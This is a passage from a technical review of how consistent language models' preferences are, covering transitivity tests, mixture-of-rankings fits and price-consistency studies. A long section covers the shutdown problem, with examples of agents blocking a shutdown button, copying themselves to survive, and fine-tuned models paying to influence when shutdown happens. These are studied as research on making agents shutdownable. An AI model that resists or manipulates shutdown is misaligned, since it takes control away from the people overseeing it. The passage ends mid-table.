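The researchers allowed up to five components and used the weights πₖ to calculate an effective number of components. This number is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. When they fitted the mixture to people's answers from the Moral Machine, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The table shows the results for five of the seven language models. An asterisk marks fits that failed the researchers' checks for a stable solution.

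| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |

Four of the 28 fits failed these checks, including the ones with the highest count for jokes and the lowest count above 1. Counts near 5 are also doubtful because the model allows no more than five components. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

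Some components are easy to interpret. The largest component in the human answers corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals, and Gemma 4 31B's only component is similar. The second-largest human component corresponds to sparing doctors and executives instead. We would expect data from many people to contain several rankings, so it is reassuring that the method finds them. But the two components of an older model, Gemma 3 12B, match neither human pattern.

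A model with more components can fit the same data more closely simply by being more flexible. Chawla and colleagues therefore split the pairs into fifths, hid all the answers about each fifth in turn, and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin toss. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small improvements to the fits for jokes and populations having close to one component. However, four of the seven models have more than two components on city populations, so a high count doesn't guarantee better predictions.

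The mixture also doesn't explain some violations. Eight of the 28 fits have one component, and several of these are for models whose answers clearly violate strong stochastic transitivity. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the component count is 1.00, but the median excess shortfall is 0.077, one of the largest in the study.

### Different values or different mistakes

City populations and half-lives have correct answers, so a model's several rankings of them don't reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in its largest. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They use plural values to explain only the rankings of jokes and moral dilemmas.

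The fit alone doesn't justify treating the tasks differently. A model could have unstable associations with "executive", as it has with Denver, or infer a different situation from each question. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the components and suggest looking for it in models' written reasoning or internal activity. They also note that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons.

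Even a single fixed rule can produce cycles. Suppose a model compares replies in pairs on honesty, helpfulness and brevity, and picks the one that wins on at least two. If the replies rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on honesty, B, C, A on helpfulness, and C, A, B on brevity, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

No mixture of rankings could produce such a strong cycle. Each ranking can include at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so in any mixture their shares add up to at most 2. The shares add up to exactly 2 in the opening example and to 3 under the fixed rule.

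### Rankings of moral principles

This limit makes it possible to refute the view that a model holds several rankings. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests language models against both weak stochastic transitivity and mixtures of rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tests to moral judgements.

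The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of people violating one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one description, a boy throws rocks at cows, which violates physical care. They asked five language models which of two violations was worse. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in total. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from each model's output for the first token instead of repeating questions.

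They tested each set against three models of choice:

- In the weak utility model, there is one ranking that the language model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair.
- The high certainty model raises this threshold to 0.9.
- In the general random utility model, some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities exactly.

The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed each test.

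| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These results favour a single ranking over several. If the more likely answer to each question were random, only 0.24% of sets would pass the weak utility test, but 60% did. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, one ranking usually describes them. No mixture of Bradley–Terry components can explain the 47 sets that failed the mixture test either, because each component, including its randomness, is a mixture of rankings.

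The mixture test is so strict that a nearly perfect ranking can fail it. Suppose a model always chooses x over y and y over z, and chooses x over z 90% of the time. The shares for x over y (100%), y over z (100%) and z over x (10%) then add up to 2.1, which is over the limit. In one set, Llama 4's answers passed the high certainty test but failed the mixture test. The paper gives the test's numerical tolerance only as a symbol, so it isn't clear how large a deviation counts as a failure. If a set of answers fails the mixture test, the noisy single ranking of Mazeika and colleagues can't describe it exactly either, because each draw of that model's utilities also puts the outcomes in some order.

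Passing the weak utility test doesn't show that a model ranks the principles themselves. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the violations. At the fifth level of severity, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both passed in each order, but each model's two rankings were exact opposites except for one neighbouring pair. So for 20 of the 21 pairs, the model favoured the same number, "1" or "2", whichever description it stood for. A model that always picks the first option would pass the test with a perfect ranking if the researcher always listed the principles in the same sequence.

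Averaging hides inconsistencies in a model's individual sets of answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care worst and loyalty least bad. Gemini's averaged answers passed the mixture test although none of its individual sets did. According to the paper, the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but its own results list GPT-5.2's averaged ranking among the individual rankings, in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

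Averaging can also create a cycle. The paper gives an example with two sets of answers, each consistent with one ranking.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

In the average, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so some of the components they counted may reflect a habit that appears under one wording or order. Their separate tests under fixed conditions show that such habits don't explain all the violations, but those tests don't measure the number of components.

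Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts answers better than one ranking, whereas Wasson and colleagues test whether either describes the answers exactly. A mixture can predict better than one ranking without being exact. The studies also used different models, and Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning before the answer, which might have made the choices either more consistent or less.

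### Payments that should cancel out

Asking a model for amounts of money allows a stricter test of consistency than asking it to choose between options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a customer to six language models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms at listed prices. In some questions, the models had to say how much one offer's price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between it and another.

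If the answers reflect one set of values, the amounts must add up to zero around every loop of offers. Suppose B's price could rise by $20 before B was only as good as A, and C's price could rise by $30 before C was only as good as B. A's price would then have to fall by $50 for A to be as good as C. If the model's answer is $40 instead, the loop adds up to $20 + $30 − $40 = $10, and no set of values fits, even though all three answers fit the ranking of C above B and B above A. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, a researcher can give one offer the value 0 and find the others' values by adding the amounts along any path.

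Ford and colleagues compared each direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that linked them through a third offer. They also asked for the most the customer would pay for each item and checked whether the differences between these values matched the direct answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, using 95% confidence intervals and 15 answers per question.

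| Model | Direct answer and path | Direct answer and separate valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% |

About 5% of the comparisons would differ by this standard even if the answers were perfectly consistent, so Qwen's result for paths is close to chance. In an overall test, Ford and colleagues rejected a single set of values for all nine combinations of customer and product type in five models, and for four of the nine in Qwen. But Qwen's answers about hotels were the furthest from any single set of values, with an average error of 44.9% of the typical price. Qwen probably passed more often because its answers varied more between repetitions, rather than because they fit a single set of values better. For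 flights and apartments, the average error was only 1.6% to 6.1% for all six models.

The models were much more consistent in how they ordered the offers than in the dollar amounts they assigned. The direct answers and the separate valuations clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the direct answers and paths did so in at most 4.2%. A single ranking may therefore fit most of these answers even though no single set of dollar values does. The models were judging on behalf of invented customers, so the results concern their consistency as judges rather than their own values.

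Holding several consistent sets of values wouldn't explain the failures either. If a model drew one set at random for each answer, with the same probabilities for every question, its average answer about two offers would be the difference between their average values, and those differences would still add up to zero around a loop. The answers disagreed most between the two kinds of question, which suggests that the form of the question changed the amounts.

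## The view that gaps in a ranking are legitimate

Some AI safety researchers think an agent can reasonably leave some outcomes unranked, so a gap in a model's ranking may not come from noise or from conflict between several rankings. A few of these researchers want to train agents to have such gaps. Their main reason is the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that works competently but never interferes when people try to switch it off.

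### The shutdown graph

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reduces the problem to three outcomes. In A1 and A2, nobody presses the shutdown button, and the agent does its job better in A2. In B, somebody presses it. A useful agent will spend resources to get A2 instead of A1. A safe agent won't spend resources to move between B and either of the others, because that would mean causing or preventing a press.

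If we record this unwillingness to pay as indifference, the graph has a strict edge from A2 to A1 and weak edges in both directions between B and each of the other two. It then contains a strict cycle: A2 is better than A1, A1 is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A2. If we record it as two preferential gaps, the only edge runs from A2 to A1, and the graph passes the cycle check.

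The consistency theorem implies that some ordinal utility fits the graph despite its gaps. But any such utility has to place B somewhere, and each of the five possible placements adds a preference that nobody stated.

| Place of B | Added preferences | What the agent would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| above A2 | B over A2 and A1 | causing a press in either case |
| equal to A2 | B over A1 | causing a press to avoid A1 |
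| between A2 and A1 | B over A1, A2 over B | causing a press to avoid A1, preventing one to get A2 |
| equal to A1 | A2 over B | preventing a press to get A2 |
| below A1 | A2 and A1 over B | preventing a press in either case |

Any of these utilities gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button in at least one situation. Passing the check shows that a complete ranking could agree with the agent's preferences, but this agent is safe only as long as it doesn't adopt such a ranking.

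A set of rankings can represent the gaps without filling them in. The rule is that x is better than y only if every ranking in the set puts x above y. Two rankings are enough here, one with B over A2 over A1 and the other with A2 over A1 over B. Both put A2 above A1, but they differ on how B compares with each. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues also contains several rankings, but it draws one at random for each answer, whereas this rule uses only the comparisons that all the rankings share. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) uses a more general version by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which represents an agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function.

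### The sweetening test

A gap and a tie can produce the same answer to a single question. To tell them apart, a researcher can improve one of the options slightly and ask again. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of somebody who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If pistachio and plain mint are tied for her, she must prefer mint with chips to pistachio. If she still has no preference between pistachio and mint with chips, she has a gap between pistachio and plain mint, not a tie.

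The same test could show whether GPT-4o ranks $3,000 and a car as equal, since it answered "A" in both orders when asked to choose between them. If it reliably prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when the choice is between $3,100 and a car, then it does not rank the car and $3,000 as equal. Any such gap is limited, because GPT-4o chose consistently when the sum was much higher or lower. Thornley calls a gap like this locally incomplete. The gap needed for the shutdown button is globally incomplete, where no improvement to either option, however large, produces a preference.

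A lack of preference that survives one sweetening could still come from a respondent who can't notice small differences. Suppose pistachio is worth 6 to her, mint 0 and mint with chips 12, and she only notices differences greater than 10. She notices the chips, but not the difference between pistachio and either kind of mint. A second noticeable sweetening would bring the mint above 22, more than 16 above pistachio, and she would then prefer it. A fixed threshold therefore can't explain a lack of preference that survives two noticeable sweetenings.

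The test also depends on what "no preference" means. Thornley defines an agent as preferring x to y if it would always choose x over y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, someone who chooses a fall in global poverty over a kayak 84% of the time has no preference between them, while a random utility model would give the fall in poverty a higher score. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* instead defines an agent as lacking a preference if it won't give up either option to gain the other. An agent could meet one definition and not the other. For instance, it might choose at random when both options are free, but give something up to get one of them when it has to.

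### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley wants to build gaps into agents through training. He calls the whole course of an agent's operation, from start to shutdown, a trajectory, and proposes that agents should satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

- the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last equally long;
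- the agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The graph of such an agent's preferences has one piece for each length, with no edges between pieces. In the terms Calegari and colleagues use for CP-nets, outcomes in different pieces are strongly incomparable.

A more obvious approach is to train agents to do what people want, or at least to dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley supports both but thinks they may fail. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, and even with the right rewards an agent may learn something they didn't intend. Developers can't yet check what an agent has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training. Thornley thinks the complexity of human preferences makes all these problems worse. For example, whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent that delays shutdown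 by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that delays it by satisfying the user isn't. Trajectory length is much simpler, so an agent may be more likely to learn a rule about it correctly.

He also cites two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues from 2015 and one of his own, which show that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown. If a short and a long trajectory are tied, any improvement to the long one gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. If there is a gap between them instead, the agent can still lack a preference after one is slightly improved, as in the sweetening test.

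The proposal doesn't depend on what else the agent wants. According to Thornley, an agent could prefer whichever trajectory of a given length produces the most paperclips and still allow people to shut it down.

A gap between single trajectories is not enough for this, because a real agent chooses between lotteries, which are actions with several possible results. The argument needs two more assumptions:

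- if the agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, it dislikes paying to shift probability from one to the other;
- resisting shutdown always costs something, such as time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goal.

Thornley illustrates the effect with a choice between leaving the button alone and blocking it. Leaving it alone gives the agent a utility of 1 in the first period and, if the agent is still running, 2 in the second. Blocking it uses up the first period, so the agent gets 0 and then 2. Suppose the chance of reaching the second period is 10% if the agent leaves the button alone and 90% if it blocks it. An ordinary expected utility maximiser expects 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 from leaving the button alone and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from blocking it, so it blocks the button. A POST agent compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length. Leaving the button alone gives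 1 rather than 0 over one period, and 3 rather than 2 over two. It is better in both cases, so the agent chooses it, however much it could gain in the second period.

In this example, the comparison at each length favours leaving the button alone only because blocking it would make the agent worse off. That would no longer hold if the agent could resist shutdown without any loss, or by an action that also helped with its task. For instance, an agent that copies itself to a second server to work faster might survive a shutdown as a side effect.

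### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested whether training can produce these gaps in very simple agents (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025). The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In the main grid, which held coins worth 1, 2 and 3, a run lasted four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added another four. At best, an agent could collect the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long one.

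The researchers grouped runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. In the i-th run of a series, a coin of value c earned

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ was 0.9. Suppose an agent chose the long run in each of its first four runs. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

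The researchers measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. The table gives the averages for ten agents trained with this reward and ten trained with an ordinary reward for coins.

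| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| reduced for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An entropy of 0.199 means choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.995 means a split of about 54 to 46. The agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button. The others pressed it about half the time and still collected the best coin for whichever length they chose. They learned to do so about as quickly as the agents with the ordinary reward.

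In another grid, Thornley and colleagues kept one coin at a value of 1 and varied the other from 0.01 to 100, without dividing the reward by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This is weaker than the theory's ideal, because an entropy of 0.5 allows an agent to choose one length 89% of the time. The experiment resembles a sweetening test, but the researchers trained new agents for each value instead of offering one agent an improved option. It therefore measures how well the training method tolerates unequal rewards, not how one agent's preferences respond to an improvement.

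These agents stored a separate policy for every position in the grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would generalise. It also didn't test whether agents that choose at random would be unwilling to pay to change the odds. The researchers support that step with an analogy: someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it is working against herself. They expect training to remove such behaviour from advanced agents.

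Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this step with larger systems. They fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same kind of reward, then put them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Training clearly reduced the behaviour, but neither model became fully neutral, since a neutral agent would never pay.

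### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026) objects that neutral agents can perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 99. A neutral agent that picks a length at random collects 50 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 99. If the long run offered a million coins, the neutral agent would still give up about half of them. Both agents still get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this difference. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because counting total coins would reward a preference for long runs.

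Thorstad also doubts that gaps are necessary, and gives his dog as an example. The dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running if nobody objects and to stop if somebody asks. In a CP-net, the request would be a parent of the shutdown, because it determines whether the agent prefers stopping or continuing. These preferences are consistent with a complete ranking. An agent that cares about people's wishes might well have them, especially if it treats an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous.

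This answers whether an agent would obey a request to stop, but not whether it would prevent one, because in Thorstad's model the person makes the request before the agent can act. An agent with a complete ranking also has to compare continuing without a request with stopping after one. If it prefers the first, it has a reason to keep people from asking, though its other values may outweigh that reason. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that didn't learn the right values, whereas Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that agents would care so little about people that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends largely on whether agents are more likely to learn the wrong values or to care enough about people to heed such a warning.

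### The money pump against gaps

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they let an agent end up with something worse than it could have had. The ice cream example shows how this happens:

1. The agent has mint with chips, and somebody offers pistachio in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. The person then offers plain mint for the pistachio. The agent has no preference between these either, so it may accept again.
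3. The agent now has plain mint, although it could have kept the mint with chips, which it prefers.

In this money pump, unlike the one for strict cycles, the agent's preferences never require it to accept a trade. A simple defence is to trade only for something strictly better, which lets the agent keep its mint with chips.

That rule fails if the options come in the opposite order. Suppose the agent starts with plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for mint with chips. It refuses the first trade because pistachio isn't better than mint, so it can't make the second. It ends up with plain mint, when two trades would have given it mint with chips, which it prefers.

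*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses this weakness to argue that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have gaps between anchovy and each of the other two. This is the shutdown graph with pepperoni as A2, mushroom as A1 and anchovy as B.

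John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could both do better by agreeing in advance to drop some of these vetoes. Suppose that over 100 dinners they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy 40 times, and have anchovy and be offered pepperoni 20 times. David agrees to accept every offer of pepperoni, and John agrees to decide each offer of anchovy by a coin toss. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They end up with the same number of anchovy pizzas, but 20 more pepperoni and 20 fewer mushroom, which both of them prefer.

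An agent with gaps could make the same bargain with itself. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain is always available when an agent prefers x to y and has gaps between some z and both of them. If so, incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent can get results it prefers by committing to a more complete ranking.

For the shutdown button, this would mean that the agent presses it in some cases where A1 would otherwise happen, and prevents a press in some cases where B would. The button is pressed equally often overall, and some of A1's probability shifts to A2. But people lose control of the button, because the agent now partly decides when it is pressed.

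Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with their argument. John and David, the traders in their example, look ahead when they sign the agreement but, oddly, not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept a topping they dislike to swap it later, so the value of each topping would depend on the time left and on what they learned about future offers. They also need the same expectations about these offers, or they may not find terms that suit them both.

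### Planning ahead

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent can avoid both money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it, which is called resolute choice. Some philosophers think this is irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past. Thornley argues that this doesn't matter to someone designing an agent, as long as training can produce the behaviour.

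Petersen gives a specific rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves when it works. At each choice, the agent follows three steps:

1. Discard every available plan that leads to something strictly worse than another plan does.
2. Discard any plan that is exactly as good as one already discarded, and repeat until there are none left to remove.
3. From the remaining plans, pick any that was not strictly worse than another of them earlier on.

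An agent that starts with mint with chips can plan to keep it, to swap once for pistachio, or to swap twice for plain mint. The first step removes the plan that ends in plain mint. If the agent swaps once, it must then choose between pistachio and plain mint, which its preferences don't rank. Under the third step, it refuses plain mint because that plan was worse than keeping the mint with chips. An agent that starts with plain mint discards the plan of keeping it, because another plan leads to mint with chips. It therefore makes the first trade, even though pistachio is no better than mint, and may then stop at pistachio or go on to mint with chips.

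Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never ends up with a result that is strictly worse than another it could have planned for. The agent's preferences don't even have to be transitive, as long as they contain no strict cycle. The other conditions depend on how the agent looks ahead:

- If the agent knows the results of its actions, it can simply choose the best plan again at each step.
- If chance affects the results, this still works as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
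- Without that restriction, the agent has to reason backwards from the end of the decision and compare plans separately wherever its preferences leave several open.

The proofs assume a finite number of choices and precise probabilities.

This answers the claim that agents with gaps must choose badly, but their preferences may still become complete in practice. When plain mint, mint with chips and pistachio are all available, the agent in the example will take pistachio or mint with chips, but never plain mint. It acts as if pistachio and mint with chips were equal and both better than plain mint. Thornley accepts this description. An observer who took its refusal to swap pistachio for plain mint as a preference would add an edge to the graph that the agent's actual preferences don't support.

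Petersen replies that what an agent chooses is different from what its preferences allow. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water has to walk towards one of them. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

The reply is harder to apply when an agent meets options it had never considered, since its original plan couldn't include them. For these cases, Petersen proves a limit on how far the agent completes its preferences. If no new options appear, it doesn't complete them at all. If some do, the limit depends on the number of mutually unranked options, and some sets of options always stay unranked. He leaves cases that combine unexpected options with chance events for later work.

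*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, written after discussions with Petersen, leaves open whether his rule is enough. The preferences that enter a decision rule can differ from those an observer infers from the agent's behaviour, and the agent is safe only if the inferred preferences keep their gaps. In a comment on the post, Thornley argues that his own proposal requires less. Planning ahead can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown is worse than not resisting at every length, as in the example with the blocked button, filling the gaps between lengths won't make resistance attractive. The agent's safety would then depend on resistance leaving it worse off, and gaps would mainly make the required behaviour easier to train.

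### Filling the gaps in people's preferences

Gaps are also common in what people say they want, and a developer may need to fill them to get a utility function. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, hoped to build a utility function over all possible worlds from what he called partial preferences. These are small pieces of a person's values, such as "the more people smile, the better".

In his first definition, a partial preference compared two values of one feature with everything else fixed, much like a single "all else equal" rule. Each world therefore appeared in at most one comparison, so one preference could express that two smiling people are better than one, or that three are better than two, but not both. He replaced this definition with a preorder, a transitive "at least as good as" relation in which every world is at least as good as itself. A preorder can rank worlds with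 one, two and three smiling people while leaving worlds that differ in other ways unranked. If a preorder contains a loop of weak preferences, he treats all the worlds in the loop as equal.

Armstrong assigned utilities to separate chains of ranked worlds by spacing the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. A chain of two gets −1 and 1, a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, and a world that no preference mentions gets 0. This adds comparisons between chains that the person never made, and some are absurd. Suppose she says that more social connection is better when everyone's basic needs are met, and that a safety net is better than none when people live in extreme poverty. These preferences form separate chains of two worlds, so extreme poverty with a safety net gets 1 and a world without poverty but with little social connection gets −1.

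Combining several partial preferences can even lose a ranking that the person stated directly. In an earlier method, Armstrong added up a separate utility for each preference. Suppose a person prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all equally strongly. Each preference adds ½ to the better world and subtracts ½ from the worse one. A wins twice, so it scores 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1. A and B tie, although the person said that A is better. If she adds that B is better than F, B rises to 1.5 and overtakes A, although she has said nothing new about A.

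Armstrong's solution uses least squares, as the Hodge decomposition does, to choose utilities whose differences match the stated strengths as closely as possible. With B at 0, this gives ⅔ to A, −⅔ to C, and −1 to D and E, so A is above B again. Adding F no longer affects A, because F can take its own value of −1. But like the Hodge decomposition, this solution can reverse a stated preference in other graphs. The numbering from the cycle check avoids this risk, and for the five preferences it gives 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to the rest.

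*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that filling gaps in a ranking is often a mistake, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and some values have no common scale. A person who can't rank loyalty to a friend against honesty to a stranger may have no underlying utility function for better questions to uncover. The paper recommends representations that can leave options unranked, such as CP-nets, partial orders and utilities with several components. It also denies that a rational agent has to maximise a single expected utility, citing Thornley and Petersen in support. It covers many topics briefly and is presented as a critical review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

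They suggest designing AI systems with locally coherent preferences, which rank options within a context but not across contexts. Thornley points out that POST is one case of this, with each trajectory length as a context. The context could also be the task a user sets. An assistant might rank different ways of writing a report, and different ways of planning a trip, but have no preference between being asked for a report and being asked for a trip. If it had a single utility function over all these outcomes, it could have a reason to steer users towards whichever task scored higher. Gaps between tasks would remove that reason, provided that, as with the shutdown button, the assistant wouldn't give anything up to move between outcomes it hasn't ranked.

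## Where "all else equal" fails for learned systems

An "all else equal" question changes one feature of an outcome and assumes that the respondent holds every other feature fixed. Language models may not do this, because their dispositions are learned from data rather than taken from a written list of preferences, and changing one feature can change others too. A model may fill in details that the question omits, or value a feature because it usually appeared beside something good in training. Its answer can also depend on the wording and on the other options offered. Finally, no single rule covers features that are good in some situations and bad in others.

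### Details the question leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues ask which "implied state of the world" a model would prefer, so the model has to work out what each description implies. One of their outcomes is a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. They call this an implicit lottery because the description names no candidate and the model must supply the probabilities itself. In larger models, the utility of a Democratic victory was close to the average utility of individual candidates' victories, weighted by their probabilities.

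They take this as a sign that models use knowledge of the world when stating preferences. An answer therefore mixes preferences with beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 4 to victory by one of a party's candidates and 0 to victory by the other, and gives the two equal probability of being the winner if the party wins. The party's victory is then worth 2, and the model prefers it to a rival party's victory worth 1.5. If the probabilities change so that the second candidate is three times as likely as the first, the value drops to 1 and the preference reverses, although the utilities assigned to the two candidates' victories haven't changed.

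Something similar could happen within one survey. A model might value "You receive a kayak" more highly when the other option mentions a flood. The graph has one node for the kayak, but the model's choices involve two different situations, which can create a cycle even if its preferences don't conflict.

Political scientists have met this problem in surveys of people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a condition for avoiding it. Two versions of a question are information equivalent if they lead respondents to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. In 2015 they told 3,080 Americans about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and randomly described it as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked whether the United States should use force against it, and what respondents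 believed about ten background facts, such as its wealth, religion and alliances. The background questions were about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat these facts as effects of democracy.

In the simplest version of the survey, the two groups differed in their beliefs about all ten facts. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. They were also less willing to attack it, but some of that reluctance could have come from not wanting to attack an ally. Telling respondents that the situation was general, not about a specific country in the news, did not reduce the differences in belief.

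Dafoe and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that respondents know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. The error doesn't always change the conclusion. In a version that largely removed the differences in background beliefs, democracy reduced support for an attack slightly more than it did in the simple version.

Language models make similar inferences when they simulate survey respondents. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper looking at one of 40 supermarket products, priced from zero to twice the usual price. When they asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price led to higher prices for the last visit and for a competing product, and to a later expiry date. They also asked whether the shopper would buy, and put the same question to about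 1,000 people. People bought less as the price rose, whereas the simulated shoppers bought most at medium prices, even with free products excluded.

If the model treats rival products as cheap too and the product as close to expiry, a low price is no longer an obvious bargain. These assumptions could explain the odd demand curve, though the experiment doesn't prove that they caused it. Gui and Toubia argue that the root problem is an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $2" can mean that somebody set the price to $2 as an experiment, or that the shopper happens to find it at $2. In the second case, the price is evidence about the shop and the product. The two readings have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

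Descriptions of AI behaviour have the same ambiguity. "The assistant refuses" could mean that a developer makes the assistant refuse whatever the request is. It could also mean that an observer learns that the assistant refused, in which case the refusal suggests that the request was harmful.

### Features that occur together in training

A clear question can get a misleading answer if training taught the model to value a group of features together. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons in which people always choose careful answers over careless ones. Every careful answer in the data contains a warning, and no careless answer does. The reward model scores an answer by adding one weight if it is careful and another if it contains a warning. The table shows three possible pairs of weights.

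| Weights for care and warning | Careful, warning | Careful, no warning | Careless, warning | Careless, no warning |
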